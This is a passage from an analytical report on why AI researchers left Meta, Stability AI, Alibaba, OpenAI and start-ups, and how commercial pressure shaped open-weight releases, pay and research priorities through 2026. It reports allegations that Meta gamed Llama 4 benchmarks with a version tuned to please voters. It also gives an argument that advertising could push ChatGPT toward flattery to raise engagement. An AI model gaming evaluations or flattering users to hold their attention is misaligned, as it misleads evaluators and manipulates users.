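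LeCun has often supported this with a rough calculation. A large language model of 2024 was trained on about 10¹³ tokens, or pieces of words, which is about 2 × 10¹³ bytes. A four-year-old child has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and LeCun estimates that the optic nerves carry 20 million bytes a second. The child has therefore taken in about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ bytes, more than 50 times as much as the model. The comparison is suggestive, but video often repeats itself from one byte to the next, so it conveys less information per byte than text. Language models have also improved a great deal since LeCun made the argument, especially in mathematics and programming, which counts against his lower expectations of them. His main claim, that they will not lead to superintelligence, is harder to test.

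The scientific disagreement cannot by itself explain when LeCun left. He set out his alternative to language models in a 2022 paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, and then stayed at Meta for more than three years while it built Llama. Meta also kept funding his approach, and in June 2025 it released V-JEPA 2, a world model trained on over a million hours of video.

By November, the organisation had changed. LeCun had reported to Chris Cox, the chief product officer, but after the restructuring he reported to Wang, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). In an interview with the Financial Times in January 2026, LeCun called Wang "young" and "inexperienced". Benzinga's *Former Meta Scientist Says Mark Zuckerberg's New AI Chief Is 'Young'* adds that he thought Wang learned fast but did not yet understand what attracts top researchers or drives them away. LeCun denied that Wang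 had directed his work, saying "You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do", which The Decoder used as its headline. He complained that the new recruits believed only in language models, and that Meta's product group had chosen safe, proven methods over FAIR's newer ideas because Zuckerberg wanted faster results.

That last complaint is a specific claim about commercial pressure, but it concerns which ideas Meta used, not whether it shared them. The best evidence connecting LeCun's exit to openness is Meta's extra review of FAIR's papers. The Information reported in October 2025 that this change had contributed to him considering stepping down in September.

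LeCun also said in the interview that Meta had "fudged a little bit" by using different versions of Llama 4 for different tests. He said the affair made Zuckerberg lose confidence in the people responsible and led to the new lab. Meta had answered earlier accusations in April 2025. Fortune (2026) quotes a Meta AI executive, who has since left, denying that the company trained Llama 4 on the test questions. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who ran the product group, blamed the discrepancies on differences between cloud services, according to Particle.news' *Yann LeCun Says Meta "Fudged" Llama 4 Benchmarks*.

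Neither reply addresses LeCun's later allegation, because a company can use several versions of a model without training any of them on the test. Part of his account has independent support. LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers, confirmed in April 2025 that Meta had entered a version of Llama 4 that was customised to please voters and differed from the one it had released.

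Meta's best answer to LeCun's criticism of Wang is the models it released afterwards. In *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (October 2026), Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, judged Meta's newest models similar to the best from OpenAI and Google on traditional benchmarks and behind only Anthropic's. Wang's inexperience evidently did not stop the lab from catching up. LeCun had something to gain from criticising Meta's approach, since he was raising money for a rival one. But when he left, he said Meta would be a partner of his company, which suggests a less complete break than the interview does.

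### Which of Meta's 2026 models are open

Meta launched Muse Spark, the first model from Wang's lab, on 8 April 2026 without releasing its weights. At first only selected partners could connect their software to it, and Fortune (2026) noted that this made it more closed than rivals' paid models. Zuckerberg promised that the Muse family would include open models, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026).

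He kept that promise four months later with Muse Glimmer, a model of 30 billion parameters that can run on a single graphics chip. Meta made it by distillation, training it on the outputs of a larger model, Muse Spark. Zuckerberg published a 6,500-word essay the same day, arguing that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI and that America needed open models to compete with China's. Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, suggested Meta may also have wanted to regain momentum after falling behind OpenAI and Anthropic.

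On 15 October Meta released a much larger model, Muse Spark Open, with 816 billion parameters. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies it as Muse Spark 1.2, which Meta had already replaced with version 1.3. Lambert thinks it is version 1.2 with extra safety training and ranks it as the strongest American open model at the time, but behind the best Chinese models.

| Meta model | Release in 2026 | Weights available to download |
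|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | April | No |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | July | No |
| Muse Glimmer | August | Yes |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | By August | Yes, since October, as Muse Spark Open |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | September | Not at launch, when Meta was undecided |
| Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full | October | No |
| Muse Ember | November | No |

Meta had launched Muse Wonder, which it called its most capable series, three days before Muse Spark Open. It offers Muse Wonder only through its own services, according to Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026). Wang has since said explicitly that Meta will keep releasing good open models but not its strongest ones, according to IT之家's *Meta首席AI官汪滔：不会开源最强模型，但会继续发布优秀开源模型* (2026). Muse Ember, the smallest Muse model sold through the company's interface, is also closed, as TrustList's *Muse Ember* notes, so size is not the only consideration.

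The licence for Muse Spark Open is also restrictive. According to Lambert, a company with revenue above $20 million a month across its whole business needs a separate agreement before it can put the model in a product. Products must display the words "Built with Muse", and users must accept a list of forbidden uses. The same terms cover the model's outputs, so developers cannot be sure they may use those outputs to train other models.

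Meta's reasons for openness have changed more than what it says about openness. In 2024, Zuckerberg argued that giving models away cost Meta little because it did not sell them. Meta has sold access to Muse models since July 2026, so each open release now competes with a paid product. Holding back the newest models protects that income, while releasing older ones still wins developers and political support.

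### Stability AI runs short of money

Robin Rombach, Andreas Blattmann and Dominik Lorenz developed much of the image generator Stable Diffusion at a German university. Stability AI, a London company founded by Emad Mostaque, gave them computing power and later hired them. Stable Diffusion appeared in August 2022 with open weights, and Stability soon raised about $100 million.

Stability struggled to earn money from a model that anyone could run without paying it. Forbes reported that the company expected to spend $99 million on computing and $54 million on wages and other operating costs in 2023, against revenue of $11 million. *Inside the $1 billion love affair* (Mathews and Garfinkle, 2024) reports that relations with its main investors, Coatue and Lightspeed, turned bitter within months. In 2023 Coatue called for Mostaque to step down.

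Stability responded in December 2023 by introducing a paid membership for companies that wanted to use its newest models commercially, although anyone could still download the weights.

Forbes reported on 20 March 2024 that all three researchers had left Stability. SiliconANGLE's *Three of Stable Diffusion’s original developers reportedly leave Stability AI* (2024) reports that the company confirmed one of the departures. The Decoder's *Stability AI loses key researchers and adds new API services* describes the new paid services Stability launched at about the same time. Mostaque resigned within days. He said he wanted to work on decentralised AI, which no single company would control. But with investors against him and bills unpaid, he may not have had much choice. Less than a month later Stability began layoffs, and an anonymous source told Sifted that most of its British staff would lose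 their jobs.

Stability kept releasing weights. It had announced Stable Diffusion 3 in February 2024, before the exits, and offered it as a paid service in April. In June it released the weights of a medium-sized version, under a licence so restrictive that a popular site for sharing image models temporarily banned the model. Stability responded in July by making commercial use free for anyone with yearly revenue under $1 million. In October it released the weights of a larger model on the same terms.

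After leaving Stability, Rombach, Blattmann and Lorenz helped found Black Forest Labs, which launched in August 2024 with three versions of an image model called FLUX.1. They gave the fastest version away with almost no conditions, released another for non-commercial use and sold the best one only as a service. Stability's lack of money explains their departure better than a wish to defend openness. A company that cannot pay for chips is a poor place to train models, whatever its licence, and researchers who had left to defend openness would probably have opened their best model too.

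### Alibaba reorganises the Qwen team

Qwen is a family of language models from the Chinese company Alibaba, and start-ups around the world build products on its open versions. Lin Junyang, its technical lead since 2022, submitted his resignation on 3 March 2026 and announced it online that night without giving a reason. Yu Bowen, who led post-training, the stage that turns a pretrained model into a useful assistant, left the same day. The head of Qwen's coding models had left for Meta in January.

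Most of what outsiders know about the background to Lin's departure comes from the Chinese outlets LatePost and 36Kr. Geopolitechs' *Inside the Stepping Down of Qwen’s Tech Lead* presents their reporting in English. Lin's team handled every stage of building a model and had begun to run its own computing infrastructure. Alibaba planned to split the team into separate groups for pretraining, post-training, text, images and other functions, and merge them with teams doing similar work elsewhere in its AI lab. The plan would have reduced Lin's responsibilities. It also conflicted with his argument, which he had been making for a year, that these groups needed to work more closely together.

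Some people at Alibaba also doubted that open models made money. Customers who can run Qwen on their own computers have less reason to pay Alibaba for access, and ByteDance, a strong competitor in cloud computing, kept its models closed. Some executives were dissatisfied with the latest model, Qwen3.5. Recode China AI's *Alibaba Qwen's Lead Just Stepped Down. Is China's Open-Source Moment at Risk?* lists the pressure to commercialise, the reorganisation and fights over resources as likely causes of Lin's exit.

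Alibaba's leaders gave a different account at a staff meeting on 4 March, saying that they were expanding the Qwen team, not shrinking it, and that the change had nothing to do with internal politics. The head of personnel admitted that they had communicated the change badly. *Qwen AI Head's Departure Is Linked to Intense Internal Race, Insider Says* (Lu, 2026) cites a source who contradicted them on politics, saying that Lin left largely because Alibaba had set another team, under the scientist Steven Hoi, to compete with his.

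The most useful evidence from the meeting concerns compute. Staff asked why outside customers could easily buy computing power from Alibaba's cloud business while the company's own researchers were short of it. Zhou Jingren, who runs both the AI lab and the cloud division's technology, did not dispute the difference. He replied that resources were tight and that the difference had historical causes. Current employees, who had no new venture to promote, were describing direct commercial pressure to their own managers. However, Lin has not said that this pressure made him leave.

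On 5 March Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, accepted Lin's resignation and promised to keep the open-source strategy, according to CnTechPost's *Alibaba CEO reaffirms open-source AI strategy after exec departures* (2026). Such a promise is easy to make, so Alibaba's later releases are better evidence of whether it is keeping that strategy.

Even while Lin was in charge, Alibaba published the weights of many Qwen models but sold the largest, called Max, only as a service, as 腾讯科技's *2.4T参数，Qwen 3.8模型开源，国产超大模型架构走向趋同* explains. In August 2026 Alibaba released the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, which has 2.4 trillion parameters. 凤凰网's *阿里正式开放Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B模型权重* (2026) reports that this was the first open model of the Max class. The weights come under Alibaba's own commercial licence, and the paid version adds features for business use. Two weeks after releasing Qwen3.8-Max, Alibaba released the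 weights of a smaller model, Qwen3.8-Flash.

Five months after Lin's exit, Alibaba was sharing a more powerful class of model than it had under him. An investor quoted in KrASIA's *Alibaba scrambles after sudden departure of Qwen tech lead* had feared that losing the group would delay Qwen by six months to a year. Qwen3.8 might have appeared sooner with Lin in charge, but Alibaba built it without him. Competition probably encouraged the release, because the Chinese company Moonshot had openly released its own very large model, Kimi K3, weeks earlier.

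### Which came first

| Exit | Change of strategy | Change in release policy | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama authors, 2023 to 2025 | Product group takes over language models, February 2023 | More open from July 2023 | Most exits without a closing |
| Pineau, announced April 2025 | New lab under Wang, June 2025 | Flagship closed, April 2026 | Exit before the closing |
| LeCun, announced November 2025 | The same | The same, with some models open from August 2026 | Exit before the closing, but after Zuckerberg's letter |
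| Rombach's team and Mostaque, March 2024 | Search for revenue, 2023 | Paid commercial licence, December 2023 | Exit after the tightening, with no full closing |
| Lin, March 2026 | Plan to split the Qwen team, early 2026 | Largest class opened, August 2026 | Exit without a closing |

Of the three companies, only Meta closed a flagship model after a prominent exit. Pineau and LeCun both left before that decision, but it counts as only one case. Zuckerberg's letter was also an earlier and more specific warning of it than LeCun's departure. The sample is too small to establish a rate and includes only famous companies, but it gives little support to the idea that an exit predicts a retreat from openness.

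A company's competitive position seems to be a better guide to whether it releases its models' weights. Meta gave away its best models when it had no plans to sell them, and began to hold them back as it prepared to charge for access. Alibaba released the weights of its largest model when Chinese rivals were doing the same. Commercial pressure can therefore lead a company to release weights as well as withhold them.

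Commercial pressure often affects a model's licence first. Meta, Stability AI and Alibaba all now attach their own commercial terms to important open models, and Meta and Stability require larger companies to make a separate agreement. Someone who tracks only resignations, or only whether the weights can be downloaded, would miss this change.

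## 2025 and 2026: pay, shares and compute as reasons to move

In the summer of 2025, Meta offered some researchers at rival labs more than they could otherwise have earned in a lifetime. OpenAI raised its own pay to keep people, and when Anthropic went public in November 2026, thousands of its staff became rich, at least on paper. These sums support the main alternative explanation for the departures: people leave because someone offers them more, and they can do so even when they are content with their lab's priorities.

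### What Meta offered

Sam Altman made the offers famous in June 2025, when he said on a podcast that Meta was tempting his staff with "$100 million signing bonuses". Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, told employees that this was dishonest. According to The Decoder (2025), Bosworth said that only a few leaders had received very high offers, and that these were more complicated than a cash bonus. According to *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay*, $100 million was the total pay for some recruits. Lucas Beyer, who left OpenAI's Zurich office for Meta with two colleagues, denied getting a bonus of that size. Neither executive was neutral, since Altman was trying to keep his staff and Bosworth was talking to colleagues on ordinary Meta salaries.

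The offers were very large even by Bosworth's account. Wired reported packages of up to $300 million over four years and at least ten such offers to OpenAI employees. *Mark Zuckerberg is determined to build an AI superteam* (Lutz, 2025) puts the median pay of a research scientist at Meta at about $400,000 a year, so the largest package would equal 750 years of that pay. That package averages $75 million a year, more than four times the $17.1 million median pay of chief executives in the S&P stock index (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025).

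*Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* reports that some offers also covered the shares a recruit would lose by leaving another company, so someone who seems to have given up millions to leave OpenAI may have been fully compensated.

Not everyone was tempted, and some OpenAI employees told Wired they doubted they would have as much influence at Meta. The public seldom hears about rejected offers, which makes money look more decisive than it is.

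### Paying people to stay

In August 2025, the day before OpenAI launched GPT-5, Altman announced a special award for about a third of the company's staff. *OpenAI offers one-time payouts to retain key AI talent* (Gülen, 2025) reports that key researchers would get millions of dollars over two years. Altman gave "movement in the market" as the reason.

OpenAI also let new employees earn shares sooner. Companies usually make people wait a year before any of their shares vest. OpenAI halved this to six months in April 2025 and later ended the wait altogether, Fortune (2025) reported that December. The stated aim was to let recruits take risks without fear of losing their jobs before they had earned any shares. The change also means that people who leave after a few months forfeit fewer shares.

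By February 2026, OpenAI's stock pay averaged $1.5 million per employee, according to Fortune (2026). That was about six times what Google's staff received around the time Google went public, adjusted for inflation, and OpenAI's total stock pay equalled 46% of its revenue. High stock pay is itself a form of commercial pressure, because it gives researchers a personal interest in the revenue that the value of their shares depends on. It does not directly reduce the chips available to them, since it is not paid in cash.

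### Shares in a company about to list

Shares in a private company are hard to sell, but they can rise a lot before the public can buy them. Suppose a researcher can choose between $12 million of Google shares over four years and shares in a private lab with the same stated value. If the private shares are equally likely to triple or to lose half their value, they are worth 12 × (0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 0.5) on average, or $21 million. A cautious person might still prefer Google's shares, but as a listing gets closer, the wait to sell gets shorter and more people will choose the private shares.

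According to Compton (2026), in *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*, Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees reportedly held $232 billion in shares after the company's Nasdaq debut, an average of about $44 million each. Early staff hold much more than recent recruits, and Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee*, counts at least 400 early hires with $100 million or more.

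Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* cites a source who said Dario Amodei was worried about recruits joining for the money rather than the mission. Some researchers also told Axios that they felt they had to hurry, because AI may soon do more of their work and weaken their bargaining position. This would make people more willing to move for money now, whatever they think of their employer.

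A stock market listing also affects when staff leave. New staff get their shares at the market price, which makes joining somewhat less attractive. Early staff can sell their shares and leave, though the company usually bars them from selling for the first few months. A run of departures from Anthropic in 2027 would therefore be weak evidence of disillusionment.

### Who is gaining staff

Zeki Data, a British company that analyses the market for technical staff, used public information to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering at ten companies. It excluded managers, executives, interns, and non-technical and customer-facing staff. Its main measure is the arrivals-to-departures ratio, the number of people a lab hires for each one who leaves. Nolan (2026) published the results that August in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*.

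| Lab | Arrivals per departure | Period | Average yearly growth in these staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | About 12, falling to about 2 | Second quarter of 2023 to third quarter of 2026 | 27% |
| Meta | 3 | 2025 | Not published |
| OpenAI | 5.7 | 2025 | 97% |
| Anthropic | 22 | 2025 | 152% |

DeepMind's figures are for single quarters and the others cover a year, so the comparison is rough. The ratio of hires to departures depends heavily on growth. If a lab's staff grows by a fraction g in a year and a fraction d leaves, the lab must hire g + d, and the ratio is 1 + g/d. For labs that lose 10% of their staff, the ratio is 2 if the lab grows by 10% and 11 if it grows by 100%.

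By the same formula, OpenAI would have lost about 21% of the staff it had at the start of 2025, and Anthropic about 7%, if each grew that year at its average rate. OpenAI's figure is between the 15% and 29% used earlier for technical leaders. Growth alone does not explain Anthropic's advantage, but it helps in a second way, because people in their first year have just chosen the job and have most of their shares still to earn. In a lab that grows by 152% a year, they make up about 60% of the staff at the end of the year.

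DeepMind's ratio of hires to departures would fall from 12 to 2 if it hired a sixth as many people and departures stayed the same, or if six times as many people left and hiring stayed the same, but only the second would be an exodus. In Europe, the Middle East and Africa, Zeki also found, DeepMind's share of hiring was 49% in 2022–23 but only 18.6% three years later. Competition for recruits has clearly become harder, though a share can fall just because rivals are hiring more.

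Zeki's figures exclude managers, so they leave out most chief scientists and research heads, who are the people in most resignation stories. The ratio also counts a Nobel laureate and a recent graduate equally. Employment records don't include people's reasons for leaving.

Of the people who left DeepMind in the year before the analysis, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. So 60% moved to three companies that also sell AI, which does not look like an attempt to escape commercial work. Five current and former DeepMind employees told Nolan that cash offers, the chance to get shares in rivals before they went public, poor morale and frustration at Google's position in the AI race had all contributed to the departures. Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, also pointed to DeepMind's tighter publication rules, but the data show only that the rules and the decline coincided.

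### What hiring predicts about a company's value

Companies presumably pay these sums because they expect the right people to make them more valuable. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, October 2026) tested a similar idea. It used a database of about 535 million employment records to trace AI workers' moves between listed companies in the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia from 2010 to 2022. It scored each company with PageRank, a method best known for ranking web pages. A company scores highly if it attracts people from other high-scoring companies.

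A one-standard-deviation rise in this score was associated with a company value about 2.3% higher the following year. The estimate compares each company with itself over time and adjusts for its workforce, assets and cash. For a company worth $1 trillion, 2.3% is $23 billion, far more than Meta's largest package. However, no single recruit would raise the score by a full standard deviation.

Li and colleagues also compared companies whose position had suddenly improved with similar companies whose position had not. The first group's value rose by about 10% relative to the second, but the uncertainty range is from under 1% to about 21%. Profits did not clearly rise. Staff movements therefore seem to predict the price investors will pay for a company better than its profits, and good prospects may attract researchers and investors at the same time.

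This evidence stops before the generative AI boom and covers only listed companies, which excludes OpenAI and Anthropic. But it shows that leading positions in AI hiring were already insecure. In an average year, about 27% of the American companies in the top tenth by centrality dropped out of it, compared with about 10% in other kinds of work. That turnover makes DeepMind's slide less remarkable.

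Losing people may be a sign that a lab trained them well. In *AI Spillover is Different*, Wang, Feng and Sun (2025) studied some 16,000 American companies and found that hiring AI workers raised productivity substantially when their previous employers had few layers of management and experimented rapidly, while workers from other employers brought little benefit. Most of these companies use AI rather than build leading models, but if labs are similar, those that give researchers the most room to experiment will produce the people rivals most want to hire.

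### Going back to OpenAI

If commercial pressure drove people out of OpenAI, they should be reluctant to return while it becomes more commercial. Thinking Machines Lab, which Mira Murati founded with other former OpenAI staff, is a test case. It raised about $2 billion in July 2025, three months before releasing its first product, Tinker, a tool for adapting open models.

The company soon began losing founders. Andrew Tulloch left for Meta late in 2025. In January 2026, two more founders, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, returned to OpenAI, as did Sam Schoenholz. According to OpenAI, Zoph told Murati that he was considering leaving, and she dismissed him two days later. Murati reportedly gave her staff a different reason, which OpenAI did not accept.

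*Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati's $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026) quotes a former OpenAI researcher, in touch with staff at Thinking Machines, who said the departures had "more to do with money than otherwise". Shares in a young company are riskier than shares in one that is about to list. The researcher also mentioned frustration that Thinking Machines had no clear product direction, though this had since improved. All three people who returned to OpenAI joined the part run by Fidji Simo, who was in charge of its products, rather than the research division, so they were probably not trying to avoid product work.

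Access to compute may also have influenced decisions to move. A new lab has few customers, so it can use most of its chips for research, whereas researchers at an established lab compete with paying users for chips. But established labs buy so many chips that suppliers serve them first, and a small share of a large lab's capacity can exceed everything a start-up can rent.

Lilian Weng's return to OpenAI in July 2026 seems less about money. The Next Web's *Lilian Weng leaves Thinking Machines, rejoins OpenAI in days* (2026) describes a farewell note in which she wrote that the stress and workload had gone beyond what her health could sustain, and that she wanted a more predictable role. OpenAI confirmed the next day that she was returning to work on using AI to build better AI. Her research had already moved in that direction, according to 虎嗅网's *翁荔因健康问题离职Thinking Machines Lab后次日重返OpenAI*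 (2026), and her exit left Thinking Machines with two of its six original co-founders.

A fair reading of these returns groups people by what they said when they first left. Zoph and Weng gave neutral reasons for leaving OpenAI in 2024, and both went back. Jan Leike, who had complained about OpenAI's priorities, joined a rival to continue the same research. OpenAI's contracts could explain why Zoph and Weng didn't criticize the company in 2024, but not why they returned. Their neutral farewells now look sincere, and neither should be counted among the researchers who left because of the focus on products.

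By May 2026, about fifteen months after Thinking Machines launched, 13 of its 42 founding members had left. That is a loss of roughly 26% a year, close to the higher estimate of turnover among technical leaders. The company had hardly any customers, but this evidently did not make people stay longer.

### What the leavers built

Ilya Sutskever made the most determined attempt to escape commercial pressure. He founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy, and it was to have one goal and one product. 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026) translates the company's motto as scaling "in peace", without frequent launches or a race up the rankings. Investors accepted this and valued SSI at $32 billion in 2025, when it had no revenue, and by August 2026 it had raised $7 billion, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026).

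Having no products did not stop SSI from losing its chief executive, Gross, to a richer employer. Meta tried to buy SSI in early 2025 and hired Gross when Sutskever refused to sell. Meta also recruited Nat Friedman and agreed to acquire the investment firm he and Gross had founded. Gross was better known as an investor than as a scientist, so his move is little evidence about SSI's research.

SSI also needed more chips. In July 2026 Nvidia took a large stake in the company, which SSI said would let it increase its compute tenfold within a year (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*). In August one of SSI's investors praised an unnamed new model, which the press took to be SSI's first. Sutskever had earlier said that SSI might release nothing before a fundamental breakthrough in making powerful AI safer. A launch could mean that SSI had made that breakthrough or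 that it had changed its plan.

SSI's founders got two years without customers, but they published no research in that time, so outsiders could not tell whether the work was about safety. For open research, this was a worse result than staying at OpenAI, which at least published some of its superalignment team's experiments. Thinking Machines was more open, publishing several papers on training methods and an open-weight model called Inkling, but Weng described the rush to finish Inkling as part of the strain.

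Anthropic has had the longest time to diverge from the company its founders left. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), a blogger who takes the risk of an AI catastrophe seriously, criticized the company's stock market filing. He complained that Anthropic wanted to claim a great mission and still sound as normal as possible, and that it played down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He also noted that its core plan is to use AI to improve AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails. Filings tend to sound like this because lawyers write them for investors, so the tone is weaker evidence of divergence than the plan.

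Leaving to escape commercial pressure therefore seems to work as long as investors are patient, and very few researchers can find investors that patient. Sutskever's reputation could attract billions of dollars without a product, but a less famous researcher with the same complaint would have to choose between a university with few chips and another company that has to serve customers.

### Money and priorities together

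Pay and research priorities can both explain the same departure, because scientists will accept lower pay for more freedom, as Stern's study of biologists suggested. For example, a researcher who earns $2 million a year and values the right to publish at another $500,000 would turn down $2.3 million from a rival that forbids publication. If the researcher's own lab then banned publication too, the same offer would succeed.

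The lab could have prevented the exit by raising pay by a little over $300,000. The only visible effect of the ban would then have been a higher wage bill. Spending on retention can therefore hide discontent that would otherwise show up as resignations.

This argument probably explains ordinary moves better than it explains the surge of 2025. OpenAI introduced its special award weeks after Meta began bidding for its staff, and Altman gave the market as the reason. An offer of $100 million is also more than almost anyone could reasonably think the right to publish is worth. But few people received such an offer. The thousands of others in Zeki's data were choosing between jobs with much smaller differences in pay, so a publication rule or a shortage of chips could easily have decided their choice.

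Wealth may eventually make the work matter more to employees than pay. Someone with $44 million gains little from a raise and can be selective about what they work on. Anthropic could then lose people over priorities they had tolerated for years, even if those priorities had not changed.

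## December 2025 to August 2026: product focus at OpenAI, and exits at Anthropic and xAI

In December 2025 OpenAI prioritized ChatGPT over most of its other work. Over the next eight months it lost a research leader who could not get resources, a researcher who objected to advertising, and four senior people in safety and policy. A safety researcher left Anthropic in February with an open letter about pressure on values, and by the end of March all of Elon Musk's co-founders had reportedly left xAI. Journalists often listed these exits together, but only a few of the exits show a link between a commercial decision and research that a lab stopped doing.

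### The "code red" memo

Sam Altman declared a "code red" at OpenAI in a memo to staff on 1 December 2025. Google's Gemini 3 had just outperformed OpenAI's models on independent benchmarks, and Anthropic's Claude was getting better at writing code. "We are at a critical time for ChatGPT", Altman wrote, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly declares ‘code red’* (2025). He wanted staff to make the chatbot faster, more reliable, more personal and able to answer more kinds of questions. Becker's Hospital Review's *OpenAI’s ‘code red’ forces slowdown in health AI agents* reports that he postponed advertising, AI agents for health and shopping, and a personal assistant called Pulse to free people for this work.

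Everything on that list was a product. Fortune (2025) noted that OpenAI had been counting on several of the postponed projects for revenue, because it hoped to break even by 2030. The memo is therefore poor evidence that OpenAI took resources from research to earn money sooner. Altman was temporarily giving up income to keep users from switching to a rival. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT on 9 February, only ten weeks after the memo.

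Better evidence about research came in early February from the Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026), a Financial Times reprint that draws on ten current and former employees. They said OpenAI had moved resources from experimental work to the language models behind ChatGPT. Researchers there apply to top executives for computing "credits". Several people close to the company said that in the preceding months, researchers who did not work on language models were often refused credits or given too few to test an idea properly. The teams behind the video generator Sora and the image generator DALL-E also felt neglected. One former senior employee said that people outside the main projects "always felt like a second-class citizen".

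Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, rejected this description. He said long-term, foundational research still received most of OpenAI's compute and investment, and that hundreds of projects had started with researchers' own ideas. He also argued that putting research into products improves the research, because results come back faster.

Chen and the employees could both be right. Suppose a lab has 100 units of compute and spends 60 on long-term research, including 15 on ideas other than language models. A year later it has 200 units and spends 120 on long-term research, but only 5 on the other ideas. Its research chief can truthfully say that long-term research gets most of the compute, and twice as much as before, even though the people working on the other ideas have lost two-thirds of theirs. Neither Chen nor the employees gave figures that would show whether this happened at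 OpenAI.

OpenAI's later decisions support the complaint from the Sora team. Altman told staff to cut back on "side quests", and OpenAI shut Sora down. Fortune (2026) reports that Bill Peebles, who had led Sora, and Kevin Weil, who ran the OpenAI for Science group, announced their departures in April. But Sora was a consumer app, so closing it took resources from a product as well as video research. OpenAI seems to have chosen language models over everything else, whether or not the alternatives made money.

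### Cunningham, Tworek and Vallone

The Financial Times said that the economist Tom Cunningham, the research vice-president Jerry Tworek and the model policy researcher Andrea Vallone had left over this change of strategy. The code red can't explain all three departures, because Cunningham left in September 2025 and Wired reported in November, a week or more before Altman sent the memo, that Vallone was leaving. If all three left over the same strategy, that strategy predated the memo.

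Wired reported in December 2025 that Cunningham had told colleagues in a parting message that the economic research team was struggling to do rigorous analysis while also advocating for the company. Wired's sources said OpenAI had grown reluctant to publish findings about the harm AI might do to the economy, such as lost jobs. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, responded in a memo to staff that OpenAI should build solutions as well as publish research on hard subjects, because it was putting the technology into the world. A spokesperson said the team's work was rigorous and covered disruption as well as benefits.

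A company that sells AI to employers has a commercial interest in how many jobs people expect AI to replace. Cunningham's move to METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models and publishes its results, is also consistent with his complaint. But there is no known example of a paper that OpenAI blocked or softened, so outsiders can't compare the research with managers' objections, as they could with the disputed paper at Google in 2020.

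Tworek had spent seven years at OpenAI and led its work on reasoning models, which work through a problem in many steps before they answer. He left in January 2026 to pursue what he called "types of research that are hard to do at OpenAI". One of these was continuous learning, in which a model keeps learning without forgetting. A language model normally stops learning when its training ends, and if developers then train it on new material, it tends to lose some of what it learned before.

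People close to Tworek told the Financial Times that OpenAI's leaders had refused his requests for more compute and staff, leading to a stand-off with Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist. People familiar with the dispute said Pachocki disagreed with Tworek's approach and thought OpenAI's existing kind of language model was more promising.

Tworek's case is partly a scientific disagreement of the kind Klepper and Thompson found behind many new companies. A chief scientist has to turn down some ideas, and Pachocki may have been right about this one, but competition probably still affected the decision. A lab that wants the best model every quarter has less room for a project that might take years and fail, and a former employee described OpenAI's position to the Financial Times in nearly those terms. Tworek did not oppose products, since he helped build the reasoning models OpenAI sells. The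 Information reported later in January that he was seeking between $500 million and $1 billion for his own company, Core Automation. He may therefore have gained from leaving, but he was trying to do the work he said OpenAI would not support.

Vallone's team studied how ChatGPT should respond to people who were in distress or had become emotionally dependent on it. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning, which for 800 million users is 1.2 million people a week. Two people familiar with Vallone's exit called her task of protecting such users "impossible". She joined Anthropic in January and did not comment.

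"Impossible" could mean that OpenAI wanted the chatbot to be warm enough to keep users but not so warm that they came to depend on it. It could also mean that nobody knows how to recognise a crisis reliably from text. Only the first would be commercial pressure. Vallone moved to another company that sells a chatbot, so her exit doesn't help much in deciding which reading is right.

### Zoë Hitzig's argument about advertising

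Zoë Hitzig, an economist, spent two years at OpenAI helping shape how it built and priced its models and working on early safety policies. She resigned on 9 February 2026, the day OpenAI began its advertising test, and explained why in a New York Times essay two days later.

Hitzig did not think advertising was wrong in itself. She accepted that models are expensive to run and that advertisements bring in money, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026). Her argument starts from the medical fears, relationship problems and religious beliefs that users have confided to ChatGPT, partly because they thought it had no hidden motive. The Decoder quotes her calling the result "an archive of human candor that has no precedent". An advertiser who could use that archive would know a great deal about how to influence people.

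A subscriber who pays a flat monthly fee brings in no more money that month by chatting for another hour, and the extra hour uses compute. With advertising, that hour can earn money. Suppose ads bring in $10 billion a year, and a slightly more flattering model would make people use ChatGPT 2% more. If ad revenue rises in proportion, the change is worth $200 million a year before costs. Managers can see that revenue in their accounts, while any harm to users is spread across millions of conversations and hard to measure.

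OpenAI had anticipated some of this when it announced the test in January. It said it would label advertisements, keep them separate from answers and not let them influence those answers. Advertisers would not see conversations, and users could turn off personalised advertising. OpenAI would not show advertisements to people it believed were under 18, or beside sensitive subjects such as health and politics. The more expensive subscriptions would have no advertisements. OpenAI also said that it did not optimise ChatGPT for the time people spend on it.

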